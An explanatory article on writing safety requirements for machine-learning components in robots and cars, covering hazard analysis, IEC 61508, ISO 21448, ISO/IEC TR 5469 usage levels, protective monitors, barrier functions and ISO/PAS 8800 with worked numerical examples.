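# Specifying safety requirements for AI-enabled systems: protection, avoidability, controllability and adversarial robustness

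## How a safety requirement is written and what machine learning changes

A safety requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, so that the risk it poses to people stays tolerable. Engineers have written such requirements for decades, for railway signals, aircraft, cars and factory machines, and their methods assume that somebody can say in advance how each part should behave. That assumption is harder to meet in the many newer systems that contain a learned component, which is a model trained on data together with the processing around it. A car's pedestrian detector is a common example. It may work very well, but nobody wrote the rules by which it tells a person from a lamp post, so it is harder than with ordinary software for engineers to specify how safe it must be and to show that it is.

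Poor requirements have led to deaths. The research survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) names a notable case, the autonomous Uber vehicle that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety function

A mobile robot that carries goods around a warehouse where people also walk must not strike anyone. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, uses a robot like this as a worked example. The report takes its basic definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety equipment that uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology.

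Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the robot, this means a state that can lead to harm, such as moving towards a person too fast to stop in time. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a one-tonne robot poses more risk than a lighter one moving at the same speed in the same aisle. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art.

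A safety function brings the machine into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. The robot's safety function is a protective stop. Cameras feed images to a neural network, the only learned component, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns this "depth image" into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything has entered the zone around the robot, and if so commands the motor to stop.

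Engineers specify how dependable the stop must be with a safety integrity level, a grade that rises with the amount of risk the function has to remove. The grades run from SIL 1 to 4 for industrial equipment, ASIL A to D for road vehicles, and performance level a to e for machinery. A higher grade requires a lower rate of dangerous hardware failure and stricter development methods.

IEC 61508 also recognises an order of preference among ways to reduce risk. Designers should first make the machine inherently safe, for example by keeping the robot light and slow. Guards and protective devices, including safety functions, come second. Information for users, such as floor markings and training, comes last.

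### From the hazard to the component

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers derive component requirements from hazards in autonomous systems. They first describe the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work. They look for hazardous scenarios within it one by one, since a busy environment is too complex for a single list of hazards. They then decide how the system will stay safe in those scenarios, write requirements for the system as a whole, and divide these among its parts. The paper separates requirements on understanding from requirements on deciding, because a robot can misjudge where a person is, or know exactly where the person is and still choose a bad path.

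Invented but plausible figures show how the requirements tighten on the way down. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes to a halt in one second, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot covers 1.35 metres before it stops and the person 2.24, which makes about 3.6 metres in all. With a small margin, the chain reads:

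- Hazard: the robot moves towards a person and cannot stop before contact.
- System requirement: the robot shall come to rest before contact with any person who approaches at walking pace.
- Component requirement: the depth network shall register any person within 4 metres, within 0.2 seconds of the image, in all lighting found in the warehouse, and shall miss no more than one person in a thousand.

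The distance follows from arithmetic, and the 0.2 seconds is the network's share of the reaction time. The figure of one in a thousand depends instead on what the rest of the system contributes, and existing guidance gives the least help with it. The York group behind the McDermid article publishes two detailed processes, one for autonomous systems and one for their learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, also at York, find that neither explains in detail how to write a clear safety requirement for a learned component or how to judge whether it is sufficient. In their view, someone must justify why meeting the lower-level requirement satisfies the higher-level one, and a database link between the two is not enough.

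### Where the risk can come down

The missing figure becomes easier to think about once the accident is broken into steps:

strikes per year = encounters per year × P(miss) × P(not contained, given a miss) × P(no escape, given both)

Suppose the robot meets people 10,000 times a year and its network fails to detect one person in a thousand. A contact bumper that works independently of the network cuts the power on contact, and it fails to prevent injury in one of every hundred missed detections. Half the people still in danger jump clear. The expected rate is therefore 0.05 injuries a year, or one every twenty years. If the warehouse can tolerate that rate, the network's target of one miss in a thousand is right. Without the bumper, the network could miss only one person in a hundred thousand for the injury rate to stay the same.

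Designers can intervene on each factor. Better training lowers the probability that the network misses a worker. The bumper is a form of protection, a safety function outside the learned component that limits or overrides what the component does. The last factor covers avoidability, which is how well an exposed person can escape once the hazard has arisen. For machines with a driver or operator, it also covers controllability, which is how well that person or another agent can regain control in time. The formula uses conditional probabilities because the factors are seldom independent. For example, a dim aisle can make the network miss a worker and also keep the worker from noticing the robot.

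An attacker who can make the network miss a person at will changes the sum in another way, by raising the probability of a miss to nearly one in encounters they choose. An average over ordinary encounters is then no longer useful for estimating the risk. Keeping attackers out, or making the network resist them, therefore also reduces risk.

### Failing with nothing broken

Safety engineering first developed around hardware that wears out. A random hardware fault, such as a memory chip failing, happens at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure how often such faults occur across many chips. Software made systematic faults more prominent. These have a definite cause in the design, manufacture or procedures, and only a change there removes them. If a programmer enters the robot's stopping distance in feet where the code expects metres, every robot in the fleet has the fault from its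 first day. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets out how to avoid and control both kinds of fault.

Suppose that the cameras work, the code matches its design and the network runs as its developers trained it, but a worker in dark overalls who crouches beside a dark pallet does not show up in the depth image. The function does not perform well enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards of this type. ISO calls their causes "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of the parts that do it. Examples include a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or conditions vary, and ISO singles out machine learning as a technology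 to which they apply.

ISO's 2021 draft of the standard treats insufficiencies separately from systematic faults because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it, whereas here the intended function may itself be unsafe. An insufficiency could also be classed as a systematic fault, since it too has a definite cause in the design, and the draft acknowledges that this reading is possible. Separate treatment seems right for learned components, because their worst errors often don't deviate from anything written down.

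ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so the warehouse robot example uses only its underlying idea. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, leaving attacks to other documents. The 2022 edition remains in force, though a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. At least the vocabulary part of a new edition of the ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, had reached the same stage by March.

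### What changes when behaviour comes from data

In ordinary software, a requirement leads to a piece of design, then to lines of code, then to a test. With a trained model, the choice of training data and the measure of error that training minimises replace the specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards text identifies two consequences. First, there are no individual statements to which an engineer could trace a given behaviour. Second, engineers cannot treat remedies in isolation. If they add images of crouching workers to fix one weakness, this may also change how the model handles people on ladders, and nobody can predict by how much.

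To write the specification for a pedestrian detector, engineers would have to define "pedestrian", a concept that Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "inherently unspecifiable". They would have to decide whether it covers a person on a skateboard, a child in a costume or a reflection in a shop window. In practice the people who label the training images decide, each using their own idea of a pedestrian, and that idea can change over time. The survey cites an experiment in which people labelled web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

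That experiment comes from *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014), which named the drift "concept evolution". Amershi's slides, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), give the details. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages in both sessions. Their average consistency was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the change in labels was statistically significant for six of the nine. The study is small, and the topic of a web page is vaguer than whether a person is present, so the result should not be used as an error rate for pedestrian data.

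In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in part of KITTI, a widely used set of street images for training and testing car vision. They split the question "What is a pedestrian?" into simpler ones, such as whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and asked at least 11 people each question. The annotators mostly agreed, though some cases were ambiguous. Even under strict criteria, the original labels had missed or misplaced about 18% of pedestrians. The original labels included 896 pedestrians and left out between 42 and 683, depending on how small a figure counted, which regions of the image counted and how sure the annotators had to be.

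A larger re-annotation by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, supports the same conclusion. Across seven object classes, KITTI gained 60% more labels, mostly for small or half-hidden objects and in regions that the original labels had set aside. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators clearly agreed, the missing ones came to 2.4% of the original total. Detectors' scores changed with the labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The difficulty therefore lies more in deciding which people to count than in defining what a person is. A requirement can specify which people count by stating a distance, a minimum size and how much of the body must be visible. Without such terms, a target like "miss no more than one in a thousand" has no fixed meaning.

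Partial specification, an idea Shahbeigi and Hawkins take from earlier work by Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, means writing down the requirements that can be stated and accepting that the rest will stay unspecified. A developer might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wire figure with human proportions, or require that the detector find a person in any distorted image where a human driver still can. Requirements on the data also help, for instance that the images be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Shahbeigi and Hawkins admit that nobody has a good test of when a partial specification is sufficient, and they rely on checks during operation to cover what it leaves out.

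The designers of the warehouse robot simplified the problem in another way. Their network estimates depth, and the robot stops for anything solid in its zone, so nobody has to define a person. As a result, the robot also stops for a stray cardboard box. The designers must still define a correct depth image and decide which inputs the tests should cover.

Models that no longer change after training are often deterministic, and only look probabilistic because their inputs vary so much. This account, from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes such models better than Shahbeigi and Hawkins's reference to machine learning's non-deterministic nature. If a deterministic network gets an image wrong, it will make the same mistake each time it sees that image, and so will a copy of it. Two identical chips, by contrast, rarely burn out at the same moment, so the standard remedy of duplicating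 a part does little here. A network also has no failure rate of its own, as a chip does. A rate of one miss in a thousand describes the network together with a particular mix of people, clothes and lighting, and may be quite different in another warehouse.

### Arguing for safety, and attacking it

No single test can show that a system is safe, so developers increasingly present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Many, including McDermid and colleagues, call it a safety case when it covers only safety. For the robot, the top claim might be that it will not injure people in this warehouse. Narrower claims support it, for example that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough and that the network meets its target in each of them. Every line of argument ends in evidence, such as a test report, so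 an assessor can challenge a specific claim or piece of evidence. In the York processes, each phase of development ends by completing one part of such an argument.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker typically uses an optimisation procedure to find a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a human, that greatly changes the model's output. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that such inputs often work on models other than the one they were designed for, and that researchers have produced the effect with stickers on physical objects. It distinguishes adversarial examples from inputs that crash or corrupt software, which established security standards address. Those standards are not sufficient for adversarial examples, which leave the software running normally.

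Engineers disagree about where the burden of a safety requirement should fall. Some would place it on conventional protection around the learned component and require little of the component itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps to describe this choice with its scale of "usage levels" for AI. Others want the learned component to have its own performance target, which its developers must measure and meet under stated conditions. Still others would require less of the technology where the people at risk can avoid the hazard or a driver can control it, as risk classes in several standards already do. Security specialists would include resistance to attack in the requirement, because a miss rate measured in ordinary use holds only while nobody is trying to raise it.

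## The view that conventional protection should carry the safety claim

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot replace the depth network in its protective stop with a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction. A small safety controller applies the brakes whenever anything enters a set zone ahead. No part of this protective stop learned its behaviour from data. A neural network still sets the robot's route and speed, but a bad choice now ends in a stop. The argument is that nobody needs to trust the learned component if a simple function that engineers can fully verify can always force a safe state.

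This approach then avoids much of the difficulty of specifying a learned component, because engineers can write in one line what the scanner and brakes must do and test them against it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an Analog Devices blog post from about 2018, quotes a remark usually credited to the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Protection is the simple kind, unlike a neural network.

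Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, make the argument using the terms of the functional safety standards. A hazard analysis first assigns an integrity level to the learned component. Designers then add a monitor outside the component, which stops it or substitutes a safe value when it detects danger. They check whether a single cause could disable both, or a failure in one could spread to the other, and remove any such cause. The monitor then takes over the integrity level assigned to the learned component, which no longer counts as safety-related and needs only ordinary quality management.

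The safety claim then rests on another part of the machine, which must be independent of the network. A scanner that shares a power supply or a processor with the network may fail along with it. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers have to revalidate the whole learned system each time it is retrained, because the effects of retraining are so hard to predict. If the network is outside the safety function, its developers can retrain it without reopening the safety case for the brakes.

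### AI in IEC 61508

Engineers often cite IEC 61508 as a reason to keep AI out of serious safety functions. According to Analog Devices, Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The entry behind this usual reading is narrower. It is named "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a table of software architecture techniques, near error-detecting codes and retry mechanisms. Morikawa and Matsubara connect it with systems that reconfigure themselves while running, unlike a pedestrian detector that stops changing after training.

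A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended", but should justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor. The rest of Part 3 is the larger obstacle. An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, goes through the techniques one by one, and many carry over to AI. However, coding standards suit the program libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

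The third edition will change little here. The voting draft of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), addresses AI only by referring to outside guidance. The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI released for comment under the same title, covers "class I" software, and "class II" software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it allows integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software.

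Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives non-binding guidance. It classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which depends on where the AI sits in relation to the safety function. The warehouse examples here illustrate the technical report's definitions but are not part of them.

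| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A depth network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model reports that the stop's camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the code that decides when to stop |
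| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A tool proposes test scenes for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steers the robot, and so affects how often the scanner must stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it cannot affect it | A model reads parcel labels on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on how far known safety methods apply to the AI. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, developers cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component may contain elements of several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's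 arithmetic can be class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

Engineers then combine the class and the usage level. For class I, existing standards apply at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, developers need an additional set of requirements suited to the use. According to the report, which appeared in 2024, no adequate set of properties and methods was yet known for class III at those levels. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation.

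Conventional protection is in effect an attempt to move the learned component to level D. This is difficult because the report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a protection function has to act, and a network that steers the robot does this. To claim level D, designers would have to show that the protection works no matter how often the network steers the robot towards people. The definition of level D does not specify how much "segregation and behaviour control" is sufficient for that.

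Large pretrained models that steer robots by turning camera images and a worded instruction into movements would most likely fall in class III. Their makers train them on broad collections of images, text and robot recordings. A company that buys such a model usually cannot inspect the data or relate them to its own aisles, so it is hard to name the properties the company should verify, let alone a method for verifying them. A version retrained and tested for one narrow task might qualify for class II. If the model decides when to stop for people, it is at level A1. If it only steers while a scanner guards it, it is at level C. Class III has no known methods at either level, so strong conventional protection, which puts the model at level D, is the only route currently available under the scheme.

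ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is developing it. The project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the use of non-AI functions to keep a system with AI safe as one of the part's subjects, so this view will have formal requirements. The series is unfinished. Part 3, on examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. In the meantime, a developer with a class II component has no settled text for the extra requirements that the new IEC 61508 will call for.

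### How often the protection has to act

A worked example shows how much protection can relieve the learned component of, and what remains. Suppose a faster version of the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² / (2b) = 2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.6 + 1.33 ≈ 1.9 metres

The protective field, the zone in which the scanner triggers the brakes, must therefore reach at least 1.9 metres ahead, plus an allowance for measurement error. This is enough for a person who stands still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.6 metres before it stops, so if the robot is required to stop before contact with that person, the field must reach about 4.5 metres.

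These figures don't depend on any property of the network, as long as something outside the network also enforces the top speed. If the network could command 2.5 metres per second, the robot would need 2.8 metres to stop, and the shorter field would no longer protect even a person standing still.

The second calculation concerns rates:

dangerous events per hour = dangerous commands per hour × P(protection fails, given a demand)

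If the network issues one dangerous command in 10,000 hours and the protection fails on one demand in a thousand, dangerous commands get past the protection at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of a thousand robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have one such failure about every two years.

Now suppose retraining makes the network more erratic, so that it issues a dangerous command every ten hours. With the same brakes and scanner, the fleet has 500 dangerous events a year. Getting back to 10⁻⁷ per hour would require protection that fails on no more than one demand in a million. IEC does not let developers claim an average failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for a single safety-related system with infrequent demands. Better protection of this kind therefore cannot make up the difference, and the learned component must be required to issue no more than one dangerous command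 in 10,000 hours.

Even so, this requirement is a thousand times looser than the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the component would have to meet without protection. Ten robots running continuously could gather reasonable evidence for the looser requirement in months, but would need centuries for the stricter one.

Defenders of protection have a good answer to the demand-rate problem. IEC 61508 uses failure per demand when demands come no more than about once a year, and a rate of one demand in 10,000 hours just meets that limit. When demands are more frequent, engineers specify the protection by its dangerous failures per hour. If a protective stop fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and an accident can happen only while it is broken, then accidents cannot exceed roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if the network errs every minute. On this reasoning, a sufficiently dependable stop makes the network's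 error rate irrelevant.

The answer covers breakdowns but not hazards that a working scanner misses. Many scanners sweep a single horizontal plane near the floor and may not detect a load that juts out from a shelf at chest height. The scanner gives no protection when the network sends the robot towards such a load, so accidents again rise in proportion to the network's errors. The scanner and the network may also be more likely to miss the same objects, such as pallets in shiny wrapping. An average failure probability of 0.001 would then be too optimistic for the demands that the network tends to cause. It is prudent to keep a demand-rate target unless designers can show that the protection has no blind spots.

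### Switching to a backup

The simplest protection architecture cuts the power. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more general one, called Simplex, to let operators upgrade control software without risking the plant. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler controller that is, and decision logic that chooses between them.

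In every control cycle, the decision logic calculates where the high-performance controller's command would take the system. It lets the command through if the verified controller could still recover from there, and otherwise switches to the verified controller. The switch has to come early because inertia can carry a moving machine into danger even after the verified controller has taken over. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 0.2 metres in a cycle of a tenth of a second, so the logic should switch when an obstacle is 2.1 metres away rather than 1.9.

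ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, applies the same idea under the name run-time assurance. A safety monitor watches the complex function, which may be learned, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the aircraft nears a limit. An aircraft in flight cannot simply cut its power, so the recovery function has to fly it, for instance by holding a safe altitude or going to a landing site. Most of the assurance work then goes into the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

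The argument for a simple, verifiable safeguard applies only to monitors that measure the physical situation. A limit on speed, altitude or distance has a physical meaning, and engineers can calculate where it should lie. Many proposed monitors instead check whether the network's input looks unfamiliar or whether the network is unsure of its output. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple bounds on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The report also allows a monitor that is itself a learned model, if its developers can justify its independence, but the safety claim then depends on how well that model performs in practice. If the safeguard is a human supervisor with a stop button, the claim likewise depends on the supervisor's performance, including reaction time.

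### Safe envelopes and barrier functions

A limiter can leave the learned controller in place and restrict its commands to a safe envelope, a set of actions that engineers have determined to be safe. Some engineers call this a safety cage. For the robot, conventional software could cap the speed according to the free distance ahead. By the stopping formula, the cap would be 1.3 metres per second for an object 1 metre away and 0.9 metres per second for an object half a metre away. The software would leave the network's speed commands unchanged below the cap.

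ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a weakness of such a cap in any system that does not respond instantly. A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs almost half a second of braking to obey a command to slow to 1.3. Safety depends on the robot's state (its position and speed), which a limit on the command alone does not control. The technical report therefore points designers to barrier functions, a tool from control theory.

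Write x for the state and u for the command, and suppose the machine moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Designers choose a function h(x) that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the machine can carry out at least one command u that satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. On the right, α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The inequality therefore allows the margin h to shrink quickly when the machine is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. A filter lets the learned controller's command through if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

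For the robot, leaving reaction time aside, a suitable h is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2b). If α simply multiplies h by a constant γ, the inequality reduces to a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b × (γh / v − 1)

If γ is 1 per second and the speed is 2 metres per second, the filter lets the network accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared when an obstacle is 4 metres away. At 3 metres the filter requires braking of at least 0.25 metres per second squared, at 2 metres it requires 1.0, and at 1.33 metres it requires full braking, which is 1.5. Full braking satisfies the inequality in every safe state, so the filter always has a safe command available. For a more complicated machine, proving that such a command always exists takes most of the effort.

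The guarantee is mathematical and holds for the designers' model of the machine. On an oily floor the robot brakes at less than 1.5 metres per second squared, so the calculated margin is wrong. The filter also needs a trustworthy value for the distance d. If a laser scanner supplies it, the protection remains conventional. If a depth network supplies it, that network is again part of the safety function, at usage level A1, and the inequality does not make its estimate correct. The whole view therefore seems to depend on having a conventional way to measure the danger.

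### What protection costs, and where no simple check exists

Critics object first that protection can remove the reason for having a learned controller. A tight limiter makes the component behave much like the limiter, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes, and the benefit of learning is lost. If the warehouse robot had a fixed field of 4.5 metres, someone in a busy aisle would nearly always be inside it, and the robot would stand still for much of the day.

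Designers can respond by making the field depend on speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot and an approaching walker together need only about 1.2 metres, so a robot that slows down near people can keep working among them. Barrier functions also help the robot keep working, because they intervene only as much as the margin requires. But the safe sets these methods produce are typically conservative, and a robot that has to crawl whenever someone is near will do so however well its network plans. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a delivery van that crawled past every pedestrian would be of little use.

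A harder objection is that some machines have no simple safe state. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid one hazard, but it creates another. A backup system could steer the car to the hard shoulder, but it would have to find the lane markings and judge a gap in the traffic, which may require learned perception. The backup would then no longer be the simple protection function that the argument relies on.

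Other tasks, of which reading road signs is the standard example, lack a simple check. If a car's network reads a limit of 30 kilometres per hour as 80, no distance measurement will reveal the mistake. The car could compare the sign with a stored map, but maps go out of date, especially at roadworks with temporary limits. It could use the lower figure when the two disagree, which is safe unless both are too high.

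*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists a third pattern for cases where designers know of neither a backup nor a set of safe limits. In this pattern, several learned components vote on the output, with a safety reserve. Developers can reduce shared mistakes by giving the components different training data, labelling rules, sensors and development teams. Morikawa and Matsubara consider the pattern promising with three or more independent components, but add that each may still need measures against systematic failures at the original integrity level. Voting may be the best available option for signs, but it makes the safety claim depend on learned components again.

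Defenders of this view are partly right that a misread sign injures nobody by itself, since the car has to hit something and collision protection remains in place. That is a reason to fit such protection even where a network reads the signs. But the speed limit also allows for children whom no sensor can yet see. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 30 kilometres per hour in about 7 metres, and from 80 in about 42. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one does not, even though the scanner and brakes work perfectly in both.

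## The view that the learned component should carry a measured performance target

The argument for a performance target starts from cases like the misread speed limit. Where perception is the safety function, no outside protection can replace it, so engineers must set a numerical target for how well the model perceives and test the model against it.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, drawing on their experience with BMW's first Level 3 system. Their framework guided the development of that system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks elsewhere. They find that simple protection is enough for the worst errors in cars whose driver keeps watching the road. For example, a driver could not control a car whose lane-keeping assistant wrenched the wheel, but a limit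 on steering force prevents that. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so developers might accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate on the road. Once the driver looks away, nobody corrects the gentler errors, so perception has to be good enough to avoid them.

A learned component will never be perfect. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always find a case where the system fails. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they identify. They can do this for programming bugs, but not for the occasional errors of a detector that is nearly always right. The requirement therefore has to include a permitted failure rate.

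Setting that rate for each component also makes testing affordable. To measure the failure rate of a whole car on the road would take a large fleet and many years. Suppose instead that the car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one person and the last misses two. Allowing for the limited sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

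p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

provided that the sensors fail independently. To reach the same estimate by testing the combined system, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, which is a hundred times as many encounters.

All such targets start from a decision about how much risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify that decision. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), each method needs a benchmark, such as accident statistics from the same market or the criteria already accepted for a comparable system. Developers then turn the accepted risk into validation targets, which are tests with a clear pass mark. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's target down into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but Werling and colleagues criticize it for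 being vague about how to do this.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the main guidance on requirements for learned components in cars. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production vehicles. Hazard analysis is still done at the vehicle level, and the ISO/PAS 8800 process begins once that analysis has produced a safety requirement for the AI system.

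*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, sets out the steps. Developers define the road situations the model will face and the format of its input data. They refine the requirement they were given into more specific AI safety requirements, each of which must trace back to the original requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address a known cause of functional insufficiency. They must also justify why the refined requirements are enough. If the model meets them in only part of its input space, developers must report this to the vehicle's designers, who can add other measures, such as slowing the car in thick fog if its sign detector fails there.

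ISO sets no error rates because it considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements. Instead, it gives principles for building an assurance argument in each project. Werling and colleagues see a gap in this approach, because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component, a step that ISO 21448 leaves vague.

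Two comparisons find other gaps. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for large language models in vehicles and that the document has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions.

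ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO now lists it as due for revision. ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March 2026. On 7 October it registered two projects for full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements. Later parts are to refine the general requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Work on two supporting technical reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June. All of these projects are at an early stage, so the 2024 text is still the one to use.

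### A stop sign in three requirements

Hawkins applies the process to a network that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The vehicle's safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car encounters in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. As a hypothetical example, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and encounters 100 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 10,000.

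The network sees each sign in many successive frames, and conventional software decides when there is enough evidence to act. The system's architect therefore specifies how many frames must contain a detection. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away the detections have to start. From these considerations Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The component detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
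- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The false-detection limit is ambiguous. Hawkins presumably means that the component must have a more than 99% probability of reporting nothing, so that phantom signs appear in fewer than 1% of frames. But the sentence could also mean that the component fails only if it reports phantom signs with a probability above 99%, in which case a detector that reported a stop sign in half of all empty frames would pass. The wording "The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist shall be below 1% per frame" would remove the ambiguity. Even that limit allows a phantom sign every ten seconds on average at ten frames a second, so the car must wait for several detections before it brakes.

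If testers pool the frames from all signs, a network can reach the 95% figure and still miss some signs completely. For example, if it detects nineteen signs in every frame and the twentieth in none, it scores 95%, but the car drives past one stop sign in twenty. To limit missed signs, the requirement would have to apply to each sign separately, or state how often a sign may fall below 95%.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that machine learning engineers can use. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score rises when the network misses fewer signs, reports fewer phantoms and draws its boxes more accurately around the signs. It measures position by how much the predicted box overlaps the labelled one, not in metres. Hawkins accepts that somebody must justify the 0.90, for instance by showing that a sign placed more than 1.2 metres off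 would also fail the overlap test. However, a combined score can stay the same while missed signs increase and phantoms decrease. It seems wiser to use the score to choose between candidate networks and to keep separate limits for accepting one.

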